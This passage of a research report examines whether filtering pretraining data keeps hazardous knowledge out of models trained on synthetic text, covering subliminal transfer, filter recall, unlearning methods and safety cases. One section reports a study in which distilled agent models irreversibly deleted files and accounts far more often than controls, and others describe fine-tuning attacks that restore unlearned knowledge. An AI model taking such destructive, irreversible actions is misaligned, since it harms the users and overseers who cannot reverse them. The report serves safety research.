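With 1,200 equations and 1,000 unknowns, the student can solve for every weight and then calculate the class of each of the 300 inputs it never trained on. The classes alone would show only whether each score was positive or negative, which isn't enough to recover the weights exactly.

GPT-2 is far more complicated than a weighted sum, and its students never fully recovered the teacher. The leak also depended on the temperature setting. A high temperature flattens the probabilities, which makes small differences between unlikely classes easier to learn. Behrens and Zdeborová used a temperature of 20 for GPT-2, while Mansurov and colleagues used 1. Removing the smallest probabilities reduced the leak in a related experiment, so Behrens and Zdeborová suspect that the common practice of keeping only the most likely tokens might prevent it. But Dubiński and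 colleagues got partial transfer with only 32 tokens per position, so this may not be a complete safeguard.

For filtering, the main limitation is that the student trained on the same task as the teacher, with the same kind of sequence and probabilities for the same 1,000 classes. In the gallium example, this is like giving a student the teacher's probabilities for the melting points of 80 metals and then asking about 20 others. Data about unrelated subjects might reveal much less. Another reason not to expect leaks on the scale of the GPT-2 result is that the web passages Borkar and colleagues withheld didn't return through the teacher's probabilities.

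### Unsafe behaviour in filtered agent records

*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) shows that behaviour can pass from teacher to student even when a filter removes the obvious keywords. The researchers trained a teacher model to favour deleting files and accounts, then had it write plans for harmless tasks. They discarded every plan that contained words such as "delete" or "wipe" and trained students on the rest. In a simulated environment, these students irreversibly destroyed something in 33.9% of episodes, compared with 6.4% for the original model and 11.2% for students of a control teacher that had learned the same tasks with reversible actions.

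Results varied widely between training runs, and the researchers couldn't identify what in the plans transmitted the behaviour. The student models already had the knowledge needed to delete a file, so the experiment shows a change in propensity and gives almost no evidence about whether knowledge can be transmitted this way.

### Where hidden transfer is most likely

Most of the pipelines that developers have described leave little opportunity for hidden transfer of facts, because the student trains on text from another company's model, without access to the generator's probabilities or a shared base model. A student pretrained from scratch on filtered text also shares no starting weights with the generator. In this arrangement, concern about facts that the generator states openly is much better supported.

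*Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites work by Draganov and colleagues in which traits passed between different models when the prompts covered a broad range of subjects, as a large synthetic dataset would. According to *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), a teacher model can pass on hidden traits even when it faithfully paraphrases other text, so rewriting a source document doesn't necessarily prevent transfer. Both results are about traits, and extending them to hazardous facts is still a guess.

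The risk is more plausible when a developer trains a small filtered model by logit distillation from its own larger, unfiltered one. The two models may share an architecture and a vocabulary, and the small model receives the larger model's probabilities at every position in the text. Some of that text will be close to the removed subject, because a filter for hazardous biology leaves most ordinary biology in place. There, the larger model may give noticeable probability to terms that the filter removed, so the small model could be trained on those probabilities even if the developer filtered every document perfectly.

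No well-known study seems to have tested this with WMDP or any other set of real facts. Researchers could start safely with invented facts, such as the melting points of a few hundred imaginary metals. They would teach one set of values to one copy of a model and a different set to another, then distil each copy into its own student using text that never mentions the metals. Both teachers would have been trained on the same format, so if each student's answers to open questions matched its own teacher's values more often than the other teacher's, the facts themselves must have passed from teacher to student.

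## Whether a second filter catches hazardous knowledge in synthetic text

The simplest remedy is to filter the generator's output before the student trains on it. In the gallium example, the developer would discard any chapter of the textbook that gives the melting point. Such a filter could remove facts that the text states, if it can detect them in a generator's prose, but it can't remove the hidden signals described in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough* and the work on subliminal learning.

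The developer also needs a filter that targets the hazardous knowledge. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing sexual content and personal data from a language model's pretraining text, and leaves detection of individual harms to future work. Running those filters again on synthetic text would not catch hazardous biology.

### How developers train and test a filter

To train a filter, developers collect documents, label each one as on or off the target subject, and fit a classifier to the labels. They test it on labelled documents held back from training. Filter recall is the share of targeted documents that the filter catches, and precision is the share of flagged documents that are on the subject. If 100 of 1,000 textbook chapters give gallium's melting point, and a filter flags 120 chapters including 90 of those 100, its recall is 90% and its precision is 75%. Developers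 can usually raise recall by flagging more documents, which lowers precision.

O'Brien and colleagues started with labelled examples that were almost all scientific papers, so they added Llama's rewritten articles, lectures and exams. They also had a larger Llama model label about 75,000 web pages. Their test set combined all of these.

| Test documents | Close to hazardous biology | Other |
|---|---|---|
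| Papers and other documents with existing labels | 2,444 | 7,483 |
| Model-written articles, lectures and exams | 7,338 | 5,401 |
| Web pages labelled by Llama | 1,027 | 6,637 |

On this mixed set, the blocklist had 98.21% recall and 44.02% precision.

The web pages make the recall figure look more general than it is. O'Brien and colleagues took them from pages that the blocklist had already flagged, so it could not miss any of them. The published figures are consistent with this. Recall without the web pages was 98.02%, or about 9,588 of 9,782 documents, and counting all 1,027 web pages as caught gives 10,615 of 10,809, or 98.21%. The test therefore doesn't measure how many relevant web pages the blocklist misses because they contain fewer than two of the listed terms.

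The researchers didn't measure the filter's recall on the real training data, because labelling enough of it would have been too much work. They inferred that recall was high enough from the filtered models' low scores on hazardous biology. Those scores are reasonable evidence about the text they filtered, but a developer would have to train another model to get the same evidence for a new kind of text.

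Precision on the web was also much lower than 44%. Llama classified only about 11% of the 75,000 flagged pages as close to hazardous biology. The classifier that reviewed flagged documents made similar mistakes. For example, it removed a report on oil prices during the pandemic and a Wikipedia article about a cancelled basketball tournament.

Low precision matters less for synthetic text, because a developer can generate another chapter to replace a harmless one that the filter removed. A stricter filter might therefore make sense for synthetic text than for web text. But if the filter rejects nearly every chapter about viruses, generating more chapters won't restore the harmless virology.

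### What 98% recall means for synthetic text

Models had written about two-thirds of the hazard-related test documents, so the 98% figure is evidence about synthetic text. The blocklist missed about 194 documents that weren't web pages. Even if all of them were rewrites, the blocklist caught at least 97% of the rewrites.

However, these rewrites were unusually easy for a keyword filter to catch, because the article and lecture prompts required the generator to keep all technical terms, and the blocklist came from papers in the same collection. The result is good evidence about faithful rewrites of scientific papers, but much weaker evidence about text that a generator writes from memory for a different kind of reader. For example, a blocklist containing "gallium" and "melting point" would miss a children's book that explains that a spoon made of a certain silvery metal droops in a cup of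 warm tea.

Translation could cause similar problems. O'Brien and colleagues trained their classifier only on English, and they suspect that translation exercises caused some of its false alarms. An English blocklist might instead miss a translated document, although Latin species names and abbreviations would often survive translation. NVIDIA's synthetic pretraining data includes translated web pages, so a developer who reused it would need to test the filter in each language.

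*Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) includes a small, indirect measurement of how rewriting affects detection. Language models without safety restrictions rewrote 200 forum posts that OpenAI's moderation tool had flagged as harmful, and the tool still flagged 184 of the rewrites. The other 16 may have lost their harmful content, or the tool may have missed it, so rewriting reduced the filter's recall by at most 8 percentage points. But these posts were abusive or otherwise harmful, and the result may not hold for scientific facts.

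A filter doesn't always perform worse on a new kind of text. Rathi and Radford trained their medical classifiers on data that was about three-quarters academic papers. Their token classifier had an F1 score of 0.856 on a mixture like its training data and 0.894 on educational web pages alone. F1 ranges from 0 to 1 and is high only if precision and recall are both high. Their document classifier also did slightly better on the web pages. Perhaps people state their subject more plainly when they write for learners. Model-written textbooks might be similarly plain, which could make them easier to filter than ordinary web text.

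### Why Anthropic's best-scoring classifier failed on real data

Chen and colleagues had no labelled documents about weapons, so they used models to write some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the harmless examples by answering ordinary biology and chemistry questions from MMLU, and a version of the same model that complies with all requests wrote the harmful ones by answering WMDP questions.

The researchers compared several kinds of classifier on these documents. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules about what counted as harmful, had the best F1 score, at 0.96. A much smaller model they fine-tuned for the task scored 0.94. Claude was too expensive to run over the whole pretraining set, so they used the small classifier for that and tried adding Claude as a second step.

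The modest drop in hazard scores that the researchers reported came from the small classifier alone. With Claude as the second step, the hazard score was slightly higher than that of a model trained on unfiltered data. Filtering out hazardous text shouldn't teach a model more about the subject, so the increase may be noise. If Claude's role was to clear documents that the small classifier had flagged, it may have cleared too many hazardous ones. Claude never filtered the whole dataset alone, so the experiment doesn't show how it would have done without the first step.

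A high test score did not predict a useful filter. One explanation Chen and colleagues suggest is that real pretraining documents differ too much from the synthetic test documents. Another is that harm may be hard to define in a prompt, whereas a fine-tuned classifier can learn from labelled examples.

The classifier did well on synthetic text and badly on real documents. A second filter might fail in the opposite direction, because a developer checking a generator's output would be moving from real documents to synthetic ones. The experiment is therefore a general warning about relying on test scores, and the score of 0.96 is mildly encouraging about filtering synthetic text. But the test was probably easier than filtering a textbook. Each harmful document answered a question about a hazardous subject, so the subject was presumably central to the text.

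### A fact mentioned in passing

A document filter could easily miss a single sentence about gallium's melting point in a textbook chapter about metals. O'Brien's classifier partly avoids this problem by splitting long documents into pieces and flagging the document if any piece scores too high. But a piece can be thousands of words long, so one sentence may still have little effect on its score.

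Rathi and Radford measured how often medical text appears in documents that are mainly about something else. Their token classifier found at least one medical token in about 77% of the educational web pages they used, and 37% of the pages were more than one-tenth medical. Their document filter flagged only 18% of the pages, so at least 19% were more than one-tenth medical but still passed. Only half of the tokens in the flagged pages were medical, so removing those pages also discarded a lot of harmless text.

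Token filters handle passing mentions much better, because they can remove the sentence about gallium and keep the rest of the chapter. Rathi and Radford used models that read the text on both sides of each token to tell, for example, whether "virus" refers to biology or computer security. They labeled whole phrases such as "insert the catheter", since removing only "catheter" would leave part of the instruction in place.

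Training a token filter may not require labelling individual tokens. When Rathi and Radford gave every token the label of its whole document and trained a token classifier on those labels, the resulting filter was only slightly worse. A developer with labelled documents could therefore build a token filter for synthetic text fairly cheaply. Nobody seems to have published such a filter's recall on text that a generator produced from what it learned in training.

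### Facts spread over several documents

Sometimes no single passage states the removed fact. Suppose a token filter deletes the melting point from the reasoning trace about heating gallium, but leaves the calculation. The remaining text says that warming 10 g of the metal from 20 °C to the point where it melts takes 36 joules, and that each gram needs 0.37 joules per degree. Anyone can recover the missing number:

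20 + 36 / (10 × 0.37) ≈ 29.7 °C

The same clues could also be split between two documents. A document filter judges each document separately, so it would find the fact in neither. A token filter would miss it too, because each number looks harmless in its context.

It is less clear whether a student would put the clues together during training. Rathi and Radford cite *Connecting the dots*, a 2024 paper by Treutlein and colleagues on language models that infer hidden structure from scattered training data. They suggest that such inference may be a weakness of the version of token filtering that lets the model read the medical tokens. Token removal takes away more of the clues, but only those the classifier recognises.

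A broader filter would help, because removing everything about gallium, including its heat capacity, would remove the clues along with the fact. The wide filter in *Deep Ignorance* has this advantage, but it also removes some ordinary biology.

### Dual-use science

Recall also depends on what the developer counts as hazardous. Rathi and Radford counted virology and immunology as medicine but excluded public health and epidemiology. A synthetic chapter on how a disease spreads could easily include material from both groups. Two careful people might label it differently, and the same filter would then have a different measured recall.

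The line is even harder to draw for hazardous biology, because so much of the knowledge is dual-use. O'Brien and colleagues set this problem aside and used WMDP-Bio to define their target. That is sensible for an experiment, but a developer would have to decide which parts of a biology course the student may learn. Neither document filters nor token filters can solve this problem, because even a token filter, which can separate two subjects on the same page, can't separate the helpful and harmful uses of a single sentence.

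A filtered dataset is clean only by the standard of whoever labelled it. *No Safe Dose* (2026) makes this point about image generators, where a training set with "0%" unsafe images is one in which the classifier used to build it found none. The researchers then removed every image that any of their other classifiers flagged, and the models still produced some unsafe images, so missed images were evidently not the whole explanation. Models can combine ordinary visual concepts into unsafe images more easily than they can guess a specific fact such as a melting point.

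### How much hazardous text remains after filtering

A simple formula shows how a small amount of synthetic text could leave more hazardous material than a much larger web dataset. For each source, multiply the number of tokens by the share that is hazardous and by the share of that material the filter misses, then add up the results:

residue = sum over sources of tokens × hazardous share × (1 − recall)

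Here is an example with one web source and one synthetic source.

| Source | Tokens | Hazardous share | Recall | Hazardous tokens left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web | 500 billion | 0.1% | 98% | 10 million |
| Synthetic | 50 billion | 0.2% | 70% | 30 million |

The synthetic text is a tenth the size of the web data, but after filtering it contains three times as much hazardous material. The second filter would need 90% recall to reduce this to 10 million tokens, the amount left in the web data. A filter with 70% recall is still useful, because without it all 100 million hazardous synthetic tokens would reach the student.

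Every input except the 98% is invented. The 0.1% share may be much too low for the broad kind of proxy knowledge that *Deep Ignorance* targeted. Its blocklist flagged 8.42% of the pretraining documents. If about 11% of those were relevant, as in the sample that Llama labelled, nearly 1% of all the documents would be relevant, and the web residue would be about 100 million tokens. But Llama was instructed to count borderline cases, so this estimate is probably on the high side.

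The 98% figure doesn't quite fit the formula, because it is a share of documents and the formula uses a share of tokens. A filter that misses only short documents would miss less than 2% of the hazardous tokens, but one that misses passing mentions in long documents could miss much more. The test may not show how often the filter misses passing mentions, because most documents in the test set were about the subject throughout.

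### Why token counts are only a rough guide

The 30 million tokens in the example are about 300 times the amount of medical text that restored the fluency of Glarou and Jaggi's largest document-filtered model, but only a tenth of the amount used in the fine-tuning attack in *Deep Ignorance*. They could matter a great deal or fairly little. What the student learns may also depend on how often the text repeats each fact. A million tokens that restate one fact in different words may teach it thoroughly and nothing else, but if they mention thousands of facts once each, the student may be unable to recall most of them.

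The effect of text that a filter misses may not be proportional to its quantity. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and treated Spanish as the unwanted knowledge. When they deliberately let even a small percentage of the Spanish stories through the filter, the model's Spanish improved considerably. Rathi and Radford found something similar when they randomly reversed some of their classifier's labels. A slight increase in errors made filtering much less effective, and further errors reduced its effectiveness by less.

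These results suggest that the first few missed documents are the most harmful, but the results may exaggerate the danger for individual facts. A model can learn common Spanish words from a small sample because any Spanish story contains them, but a story about one metal doesn't teach it the melting point of another.

When Rathi and Radford left the first 40% of training unfiltered, filtering was about ten times less effective than when they applied it throughout. But starting the filter later also let more medical text through, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of timing from the effect of quantity. It therefore doesn't show that hazardous text is harmless late in training, when most of Olmo 3's synthetic data appears.

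Some text may also improve a hazardous ability without looking hazardous. Rathi and Radford point out that their classifier identifies tokens related to medical knowledge, which are not always the tokens that most improve medical ability. The formula leaves out any text that helps indirectly.

### A method that tolerates missed documents

A developer could try to limit the damage from documents that a filter misses. Shilov and colleagues set aside a small part of a network for an unwanted subject, in this case Spanish. Documents labelled as Spanish could change only that part, and after training the researchers set its weights to zero. Unlabelled Spanish stories also mostly changed that part, presumably because it already handled Spanish. As more Spanish stories went unlabelled, the model's Spanish improved more slowly than it did with ordinary filtering.

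The method also worked for biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia, where it needed about 6% more compute to reach the same level of general knowledge. It could be useful for synthetic text, where the filter's recall is uncertain. But the models tested were very small, and the researchers removed a whole language and a whole field of science. A single sentence about gallium in a chapter on metals might not be enough to direct the learning to the right part of the network.

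### Measuring recall on a generator's text

Developers often check a filter by reading some of the documents it flagged, which can reveal false alarms but not how much the filter missed. In *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), researchers ran a safety classifier published by Maini and colleagues on web data collected for Olmo 3, then audited the results. Of 975 documents that the classifier had rated as severely harmful, they confirmed only 2.7% and found 61% to be benign, including safety data sheets and source code.

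To find that out, the developer has to label some of the text that passed, which takes a lot of work when hazardous text is rare. In the synthetic example above, about 0.06% of the remaining tokens would be hazardous. If the same share of documents were hazardous, a random sample of 10,000 would contain about six hazardous ones, too few for a precise estimate.

It would take less work to have the generator write test documents about the proxy subject, in the same formats and at the same reading levels as the real training data, and count how many the filter catches. Some prompts should ask for text about a neighbouring subject, so that the fact comes up only in passing. People would have to read those documents to see which contain it, but would find many more examples than in a random sample. A developer who did this separately for textbooks, translations and reasoning traces could replace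 the invented 70% with a measured figure for each.

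## Whether generators without the knowledge solve the problem

A developer could use a generator that doesn't write hazardous text, rather than rely on a second filter to find that text afterward. The generator may never have learned the subject, it may have unlearned it, or the developer may have deleted the parameters that held it. The most informative experiments are on unlearning. They suggest that a generator can keep the knowledge in its weights without passing it to a student model, as long as the knowledge stays out of its outputs.

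### Training the generator on filtered text

The most direct approach is to filter the generator's training data as strictly as the student's. A generator that was never trained on gallium's melting point can't recall it when writing a textbook, though it could still copy it from a source document.

Few suitable generators exist. Nobody has shown that the usual ones, such as GPT-4o and Qwen3, lack hazardous biology knowledge. GPT-OSS may be an exception, but OpenAI hasn't published how well its filter worked. The filtered models from *Deep Ignorance* are much better documented, but they have only 6.9 billion parameters and no instruction training, so they would be poor at writing textbooks. Maiwald and colleagues list two biological models whose developers left out viral data, Evo 2 and ESM3-open, but those work with genomes and proteins rather than prose.

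Training a strong filtered generator from scratch is also circular, because a developer that did so would already have something close to the student it wanted. Modifying a strong unfiltered model would be much cheaper.

### Two models with the same outputs and different weights

Unlearning is the obvious way to remove knowledge from a finished model, but a little fine-tuning usually restores it. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (Lee, Foote and colleagues, 2025) examines whether the same is true of a student model trained on an unlearned model's outputs.

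They used two artificial tasks. For the language task, they trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and treated Korean as the unwanted knowledge. For the arithmetic task, they trained a 300-million-parameter model on all four operations, and treated multiplication and division as unwanted. For each task, they also trained a model on data without the unwanted part, to show what perfect filtering would achieve.

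In their first experiment, two students learned to match the filtered model's probabilities. One student already had the unwanted knowledge, and the other started from random weights. Both ended up with almost the same outputs as the filtered model. The researchers then fine-tuned all three models on the unwanted data for 500 steps, about 8 million tokens of Korean or 2 million of arithmetic. They tried ten learning rates and compared the models under the most successful attack.

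The student that started with the knowledge relearned it quickly, while the student that started from random weights took about as long as the filtered model. The first student would therefore be much less safe if a developer released its weights. But the two would be nearly interchangeable as generators, because a model's text depends on its output probabilities, and theirs almost matched.

### An ignorant student from a suppressed teacher

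A developer with only an unfiltered model has no filtered one to imitate, so Lee and colleagues replaced the filtered teacher with unlearned ones. They used three methods:

- GradDiff makes the model worse at predicting unwanted text while training it normally on the rest.
- MaxEnt trains the model to give every possible next token the same probability when the text is unwanted.
- RMU is the same method that Rathi and Radford compared with filtering.

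All three methods needed labels for less than 0.01% of the pretraining data. The researchers then distilled each unlearned teacher into a student with random starting weights, using the original pretraining text, which still included the Korean documents. However, the student learned from the teacher's uninformative probabilities rather than from the actual next words.

The students relearned the unwanted knowledge much more slowly than their teachers did, in some cases almost as slowly as the filtered model. The result was weakest for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was also worse. The original model scored about 87% on both the wanted operations (addition and subtraction) and the unwanted ones (multiplication and division). MaxEnt reduced these scores to 80% and 1.3%, and RMU reduced them to 62% and 6.8%. A student can't learn addition from a teacher that has partly lost it, and it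 may pick up whatever multiplication the teacher still shows.

### Adding noise instead of starting again

Training a student from random weights costs about as much as pretraining. Lee and colleagues therefore developed a cheaper method, UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights and then repairs the model by distillation. The damaged weights are:

θ_perturbed = (1 − α) × θ_suppressed + α × β × N

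Here θ_suppressed stands for the unlearned model's weights and N for random noise. α controls how much of the old weights to replace, and β controls the size of the noise. With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, an old weight of 0.50 and a noise value of 0.20 give a new weight of 0.4 × 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.1 × 0.20 = 0.212. If α and β are both 1, the student starts from random noise alone.

The researchers used the undamaged unlearned model as the teacher. They stopped training when the student had recovered 95% of the teacher's performance on the wanted task, or after one pass through the pretraining data. Greater damage made relearning slower but took longer to repair. At the strongest settings, UNDO was about as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and, by their estimate, used 60 to 80% as much compute.

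That saving may be smaller in practice. Lee and colleagues compared numbers of training steps, but every distillation step also requires running the teacher. By the usual rule of thumb, running a model over some text takes a third as much computing as training it on that text. A teacher of the same size would raise the computing required to between 80% and 107% of that for retraining. The clearer advantage is that the developer doesn't have to label the whole pretraining set.

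Lee and colleagues also tried UNDO on Gemma-2-2B, an open model from Google, with WMDP's biology and cyber questions. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU harder to reverse under a range of fine-tuning attacks. But it lowered MMLU scores by an average of 4.88%, and other methods offered a similar balance between robustness and general knowledge.

The test on Gemma was also much weaker than the one on Korean. The researchers set α to 0.25 and β to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. They had only enough compute to distil on 300 million tokens, or 0.015% of the amount Google used for pretraining. When they set α to 0.6, the model never recovered, and its MMLU score stayed at 25%, the same as guessing. So nobody has yet shown, on proxy questions about hazardous subjects, that a student trained from random weights on a suppressed teacher's outputs lacks the hazardous knowledge.

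### From matching probabilities to writing textbooks

These students learned from the suppressed teachers' probabilities on existing documents, not from text the teachers wrote. In one respect, this makes the result more encouraging for synthetic data. Probabilities usually reveal more than sampled text, so a student that doesn't gain the knowledge from them shouldn't gain it from the teacher's writing either.

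But the suppression has to hold for every prompt the developer uses. Hazardous biology overlaps with ordinary biology, so separating the two is harder than separating Korean from English. An unlearned generator might fail WMDP's multiple-choice questions and still mention some of the same facts in a long chapter about viruses. The student would learn from those mentions, even if they were rare in testing. Subliminal learning might also pass on hidden traits, though the evidence that it can transmit facts through sampled text is weak.

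The result also depends on what the student already knows. If a developer fine-tunes an existing unfiltered model on clean synthetic data, the model keeps whatever it knew before, as the first student in Lee's experiment did.

Further training can also undo unlearning before the generator writes any data. In *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026) used the unlearning method RMU to lower a Qwen3.5 model's WMDP-Bio score from 83.2% to 44.1%. They then trained the model on 250 million tokens of ordinary instruction data, with the life-science subsets removed, and the score rose to 78.3%. A developer who unlearns a base model and then trains it to write textbooks could easily bring back the knowledge. It would be safer to unlearn last and test the exact version that will write the data.

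### Keeping the subject in removable parameters

A developer can delete knowledge held in removable parameters, rather than suppress it and hope that it stays suppressed. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) introduced the underlying technique, which confines a subject to a part of the network that the developer can later delete. Shilov and colleagues did this with Spanish and biology.

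Shilov and colleagues also measured how much Spanish leaked into the parts of the model that were not deleted. One model trained on 144 million tokens of Spanish that were not labelled as Spanish. After the deletion, it was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens. In effect, less than 1% of the unlabelled text had leaked. Leakage fell as the models grew from 8 to 64 million parameters.

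The biology model was about as hard to retrain as a filtered one. It needed 92 million tokens of biology to match a model trained on everything, compared with 85 million and 92 million for two filtered models and 13 million for RMU. But these models were too small to answer WMDP questions, so all the comparisons use prediction loss.

Removable parameters also give the developer two models for roughly the cost of training one. Filtering produces one model with fixed capabilities, as Anthropic points out, so a developer who wants versions with and without advanced virology would have to train twice. If the virology parameters were removable, the developer could offer the complete model to vetted biologists and use the reduced one to write training data.

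Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, extended this to several subjects. They added four small modules to every layer of an 800-million-parameter model, one each for virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. Each module was active only on text about its subject, and occasionally on general text so that the model would work with or without the module. The general parameters also learned from the specialised text, but only about half the time.

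Switching off a module made the model about as bad at the subject as a model trained on filtered data. One training run replaced the five that the researchers would have needed to filter for each combination they tested. The method's results stayed close to those of filtering in models from 50 million to 5 billion parameters.

Using modules worked better than filtering when the researchers removed the labels from half the training data. With filtering, the model predicted text on the removed subjects as well as an ordinary model 85% of the way through training. With modules, it did only as well as an ordinary model 60% of the way through. This is probably because unlabelled virology papers mostly change the virology module, much as unlabelled Spanish stories did in the earlier experiment. However, the researchers removed the labels at random, while a real filter makes systematic mistakes,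 such as missing passing remarks.

Most generators also need instruction training, which could either strengthen or erode the separation between modules. Roland and colleagues list this as an open problem in an accompanying post. They add that larger models are still better at the removed subjects than smaller ones, even though they fall further behind an unfiltered model of the same size. They describe the work as preliminary, and Anthropic hasn't applied it to its production models.

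### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

Both of these methods have to start at pretraining, so they can't be applied to the strong models that developers already use as generators. Jin and colleagues tried to move hazardous knowledge within finished models, using a method called REX. It works on mixture-of-experts models, whose layers contain many small networks called experts. For each token, a router selects a few experts. The Qwen3.5 model has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token, along with one that is always active.

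REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that hazardous text activates much more than ordinary text does. During further training, hazardous text changes only the new experts, while the original experts learn to handle ordinary text without them. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light round of RMU to the remaining model.

The table shows WMDP-Bio scores in percent for three models. Guessing would score 25%.

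| Version | Qwen3.5 | Intern-S2 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83.2 | 83.4 | 78.9 |
| RMU only | 41.6 | 33.3 | 48.5 |
| RMU only, then instruction training | 78.8 | 81.0 | 71.5 |
| New experts deleted | 62.9 | 64.3 | 70.2 |
| New experts deleted, then RMU | 32.4 | 29.6 | 33.6 |
| The same, then instruction training | 63.0 | 64.6 | 55.7 |
| Instruction training with the new experts attached, then deletion | 42.8 | 55.0 | 41.3 |

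Jin and colleagues emphasise the last row. If the developer puts the experts back during instruction training, the experts absorb much of the hazardous knowledge that would otherwise return to the rest of the model, and deleting them afterwards removes it. Someone preparing a generator can therefore give it instruction training while avoiding most of the usual rebound.

The row above it is less reassuring, because instruction training without the experts returned the Qwen3.5 and Intern-S2 models almost exactly to their scores before RMU. In these two models, deleting the experts seems to have removed some knowledge durably, while RMU only hid the rest. Anyone who downloaded such a model and fine-tuned it to write textbooks would also be training it without the deleted experts, since they wouldn't have them to put back.

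It's hard to say how much biology the best versions still express. Always choosing the longest answer gets 46% on this version of the test, so a score of 42.8% is compatible with very little knowledge, but 55% probably isn't. Using cloze questions or reading what the models write would give a clearer answer.

### What the generator loses along with the subject

A generator that lacks hazardous biology may also be worse at related biology. In the REX experiments, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of MMLU's questions but accounted for 57 to 75% of the decline in score. On those subjects, the reduced Intern-S2 model scored 68.2%, and the version treated only with RMU scored 85.8%. On all other subjects, the two models' scores were within a percentage point of each other.

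A generator with gaps like these would presumably write worse biology textbooks, although Jin and colleagues tested its answers, not how well a student model learns from its text. It might also fill the gaps with invented facts. If it makes up a melting point for gallium, the student learns a false value instead of the true one. More precise filtering, such as Rathi and Radford's token filter, may leave smaller gaps.

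A developer could limit the damage by choosing generators by subject, using an unfiltered model for geometry problems and a model without the hazardous knowledge for biology. Rewriting a filtered page takes less knowledge than writing a chapter from memory, so a weaker generator may be good enough for that task. Choosing generators by subject would be less effective at keeping out hazardous cyber skills, because ordinary programming exercises can also teach them.

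### Generators that learned from other generators

A generator described as filtered may still contain the removed knowledge, because it too may have trained on synthetic data. Suppose one company's unfiltered model writes a science textbook that includes gallium's melting point. A second company removes that fact from its web data, then trains a model on the web data and the textbook. A third company chooses the second company's model as its generator because the web data was filtered. The third company's student model can then learn the melting point from the generator's output, even though the second company described its web filter accurately.

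The third company would have to look two steps back to find the source. Some real cases would take more tracing. To repair Gemma after unlearning, Lee and colleagues used a mix in which 29% of the text came from seven instruction datasets named after versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen. Google's Gemini wrote another 1%, as questions and answers about Wikipedia articles. Tracing this model's lineage would mean checking eight more generators and the data each had trained on. Lee's student models learned to match the teacher's probabilities on this text, which should have limited what they picked up from it. Ordinary training on the same text wouldn't provide that protection.

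Some knowledge will probably be lost at each step, because a generator has to learn a fact and then happen to write it down to pass it on. If each model passed on 30% of the facts it knew, 9% would remain after two steps. But the losses won't be even. Almost every textbook on metals might mention that gallium melts in the hand, while an obscure measurement might disappear at the first step.

Testing the last generator can partly replace tracing the earlier models behind its training data, because a generator can only pass on what it has learned. But no test covers every fact. A developer who found out that an earlier model wrote virology questions, for example, would know to test virology more thoroughly.

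### Labelling data and writing it

Developers can still use knowledgeable models for some tasks, such as labelling documents for a filter. A labelling model needs to recognise hazardous biology, and it will probably do this better if it understands the subject. The student never reads the labels, and each decision to keep or remove a document gives it at most one bit of information. If no remaining document contains gallium's melting point, labelling can't add it.

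The same applies to text that a model with the hazardous knowledge writes only for the filter, such as the Llama rewrites that O'Brien and colleagues used to train their classifier. Lee and colleagues had Gemini write questions and answers from the WMDP papers, partly as examples of what their models should unlearn.

Labelling becomes riskier when the labels depend on whether an answer is correct. Suppose a generator without knowledge of gallium's melting point writes 32 solutions to the heating problem, each with a different guess from 20 to 51 °C. A judge with that knowledge keeps only the one that uses 30 °C. The student then trains on a solution with the correct value, even though the generator only guessed it. Choosing one solution out of 32 supplies five bits, enough to identify the melting point to the nearest degree. Reinforcement learning could have the same effect if a model with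 the relevant knowledge determines the rewards.

A model with the knowledge would therefore be safer to use for judging whether a document is about the removed subject than for checking its facts. Removable parameters would suit this approach, because the same model could write the data with those parameters removed and label it with them in place.

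## What a safety claim based on filtering must show about its generators

A developer can filter the web data, choose generators that lack the hazardous knowledge, and filter their output as well. To convince others that the model is safer, the developer also has to explain what it did and how well each measure worked. A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument that a system's risk is acceptable. O'Brien and colleagues see filtering as a step towards "inability-based" safety cases, in which the developer argues that the model couldn't help with the harm even if someone tried to make it do so.

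### The claim as an argument

In its simplest form, the claim is "this model lacks the knowledge because we filtered its training data". It depends on four premises:

1. The filter covered every stage of training.
2. The developer measured the filter's recall on each kind of data.
3. The developer accounted for every generator, by showing either that it lacked the knowledge or that its outputs didn't pass the knowledge on.
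4. The developer tested the finished model and found that it lacked the knowledge.

The test supports the claim that the model lacks the hazardous knowledge, and the other premises support the claim that filtering is the reason. A model can fail proxy questions for other reasons. An undertrained model fails them too, but it will improve if someone continues training it on ordinary web text. A model that has undergone unlearning may fail them while keeping much of the knowledge in its weights. If filtering is the reason, restoring the knowledge should also take a lot of training, which is why a developer would want to make this claim.

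Each premise needs more evidence when more data is involved. *Deep Ignorance* does not name the generator behind the Camel science questions, but this is only a small gap in its evidence because the questions made up so little of the training data. The same omission would matter far more for a model like Olmo 3, which trained on much more synthetic text.

### Three ways the argument can fail

Suppose three developers each claim that filtering kept gallium's melting point out of their model.

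| What the developer did | Filtered every stage? | Measured recall on each kind of data? | Accounted for generators? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtered the web text, then added synthetic textbooks | No | Web text only | No |
| Ran the web classifier on the textbooks too | Yes | Web text only | No |
| Filtered all the text with known recall, then trained on an unfiltered teacher's probabilities | Yes | Yes | No |

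If a developer filtered only web text, its claim to have removed hazardous knowledge is true of its web crawl but unsupported for its model. *No Safe Dose* reaches a similar conclusion about image generators. It recommends treating the safety gained from pretraining filters as a starting point that post-training can erode.

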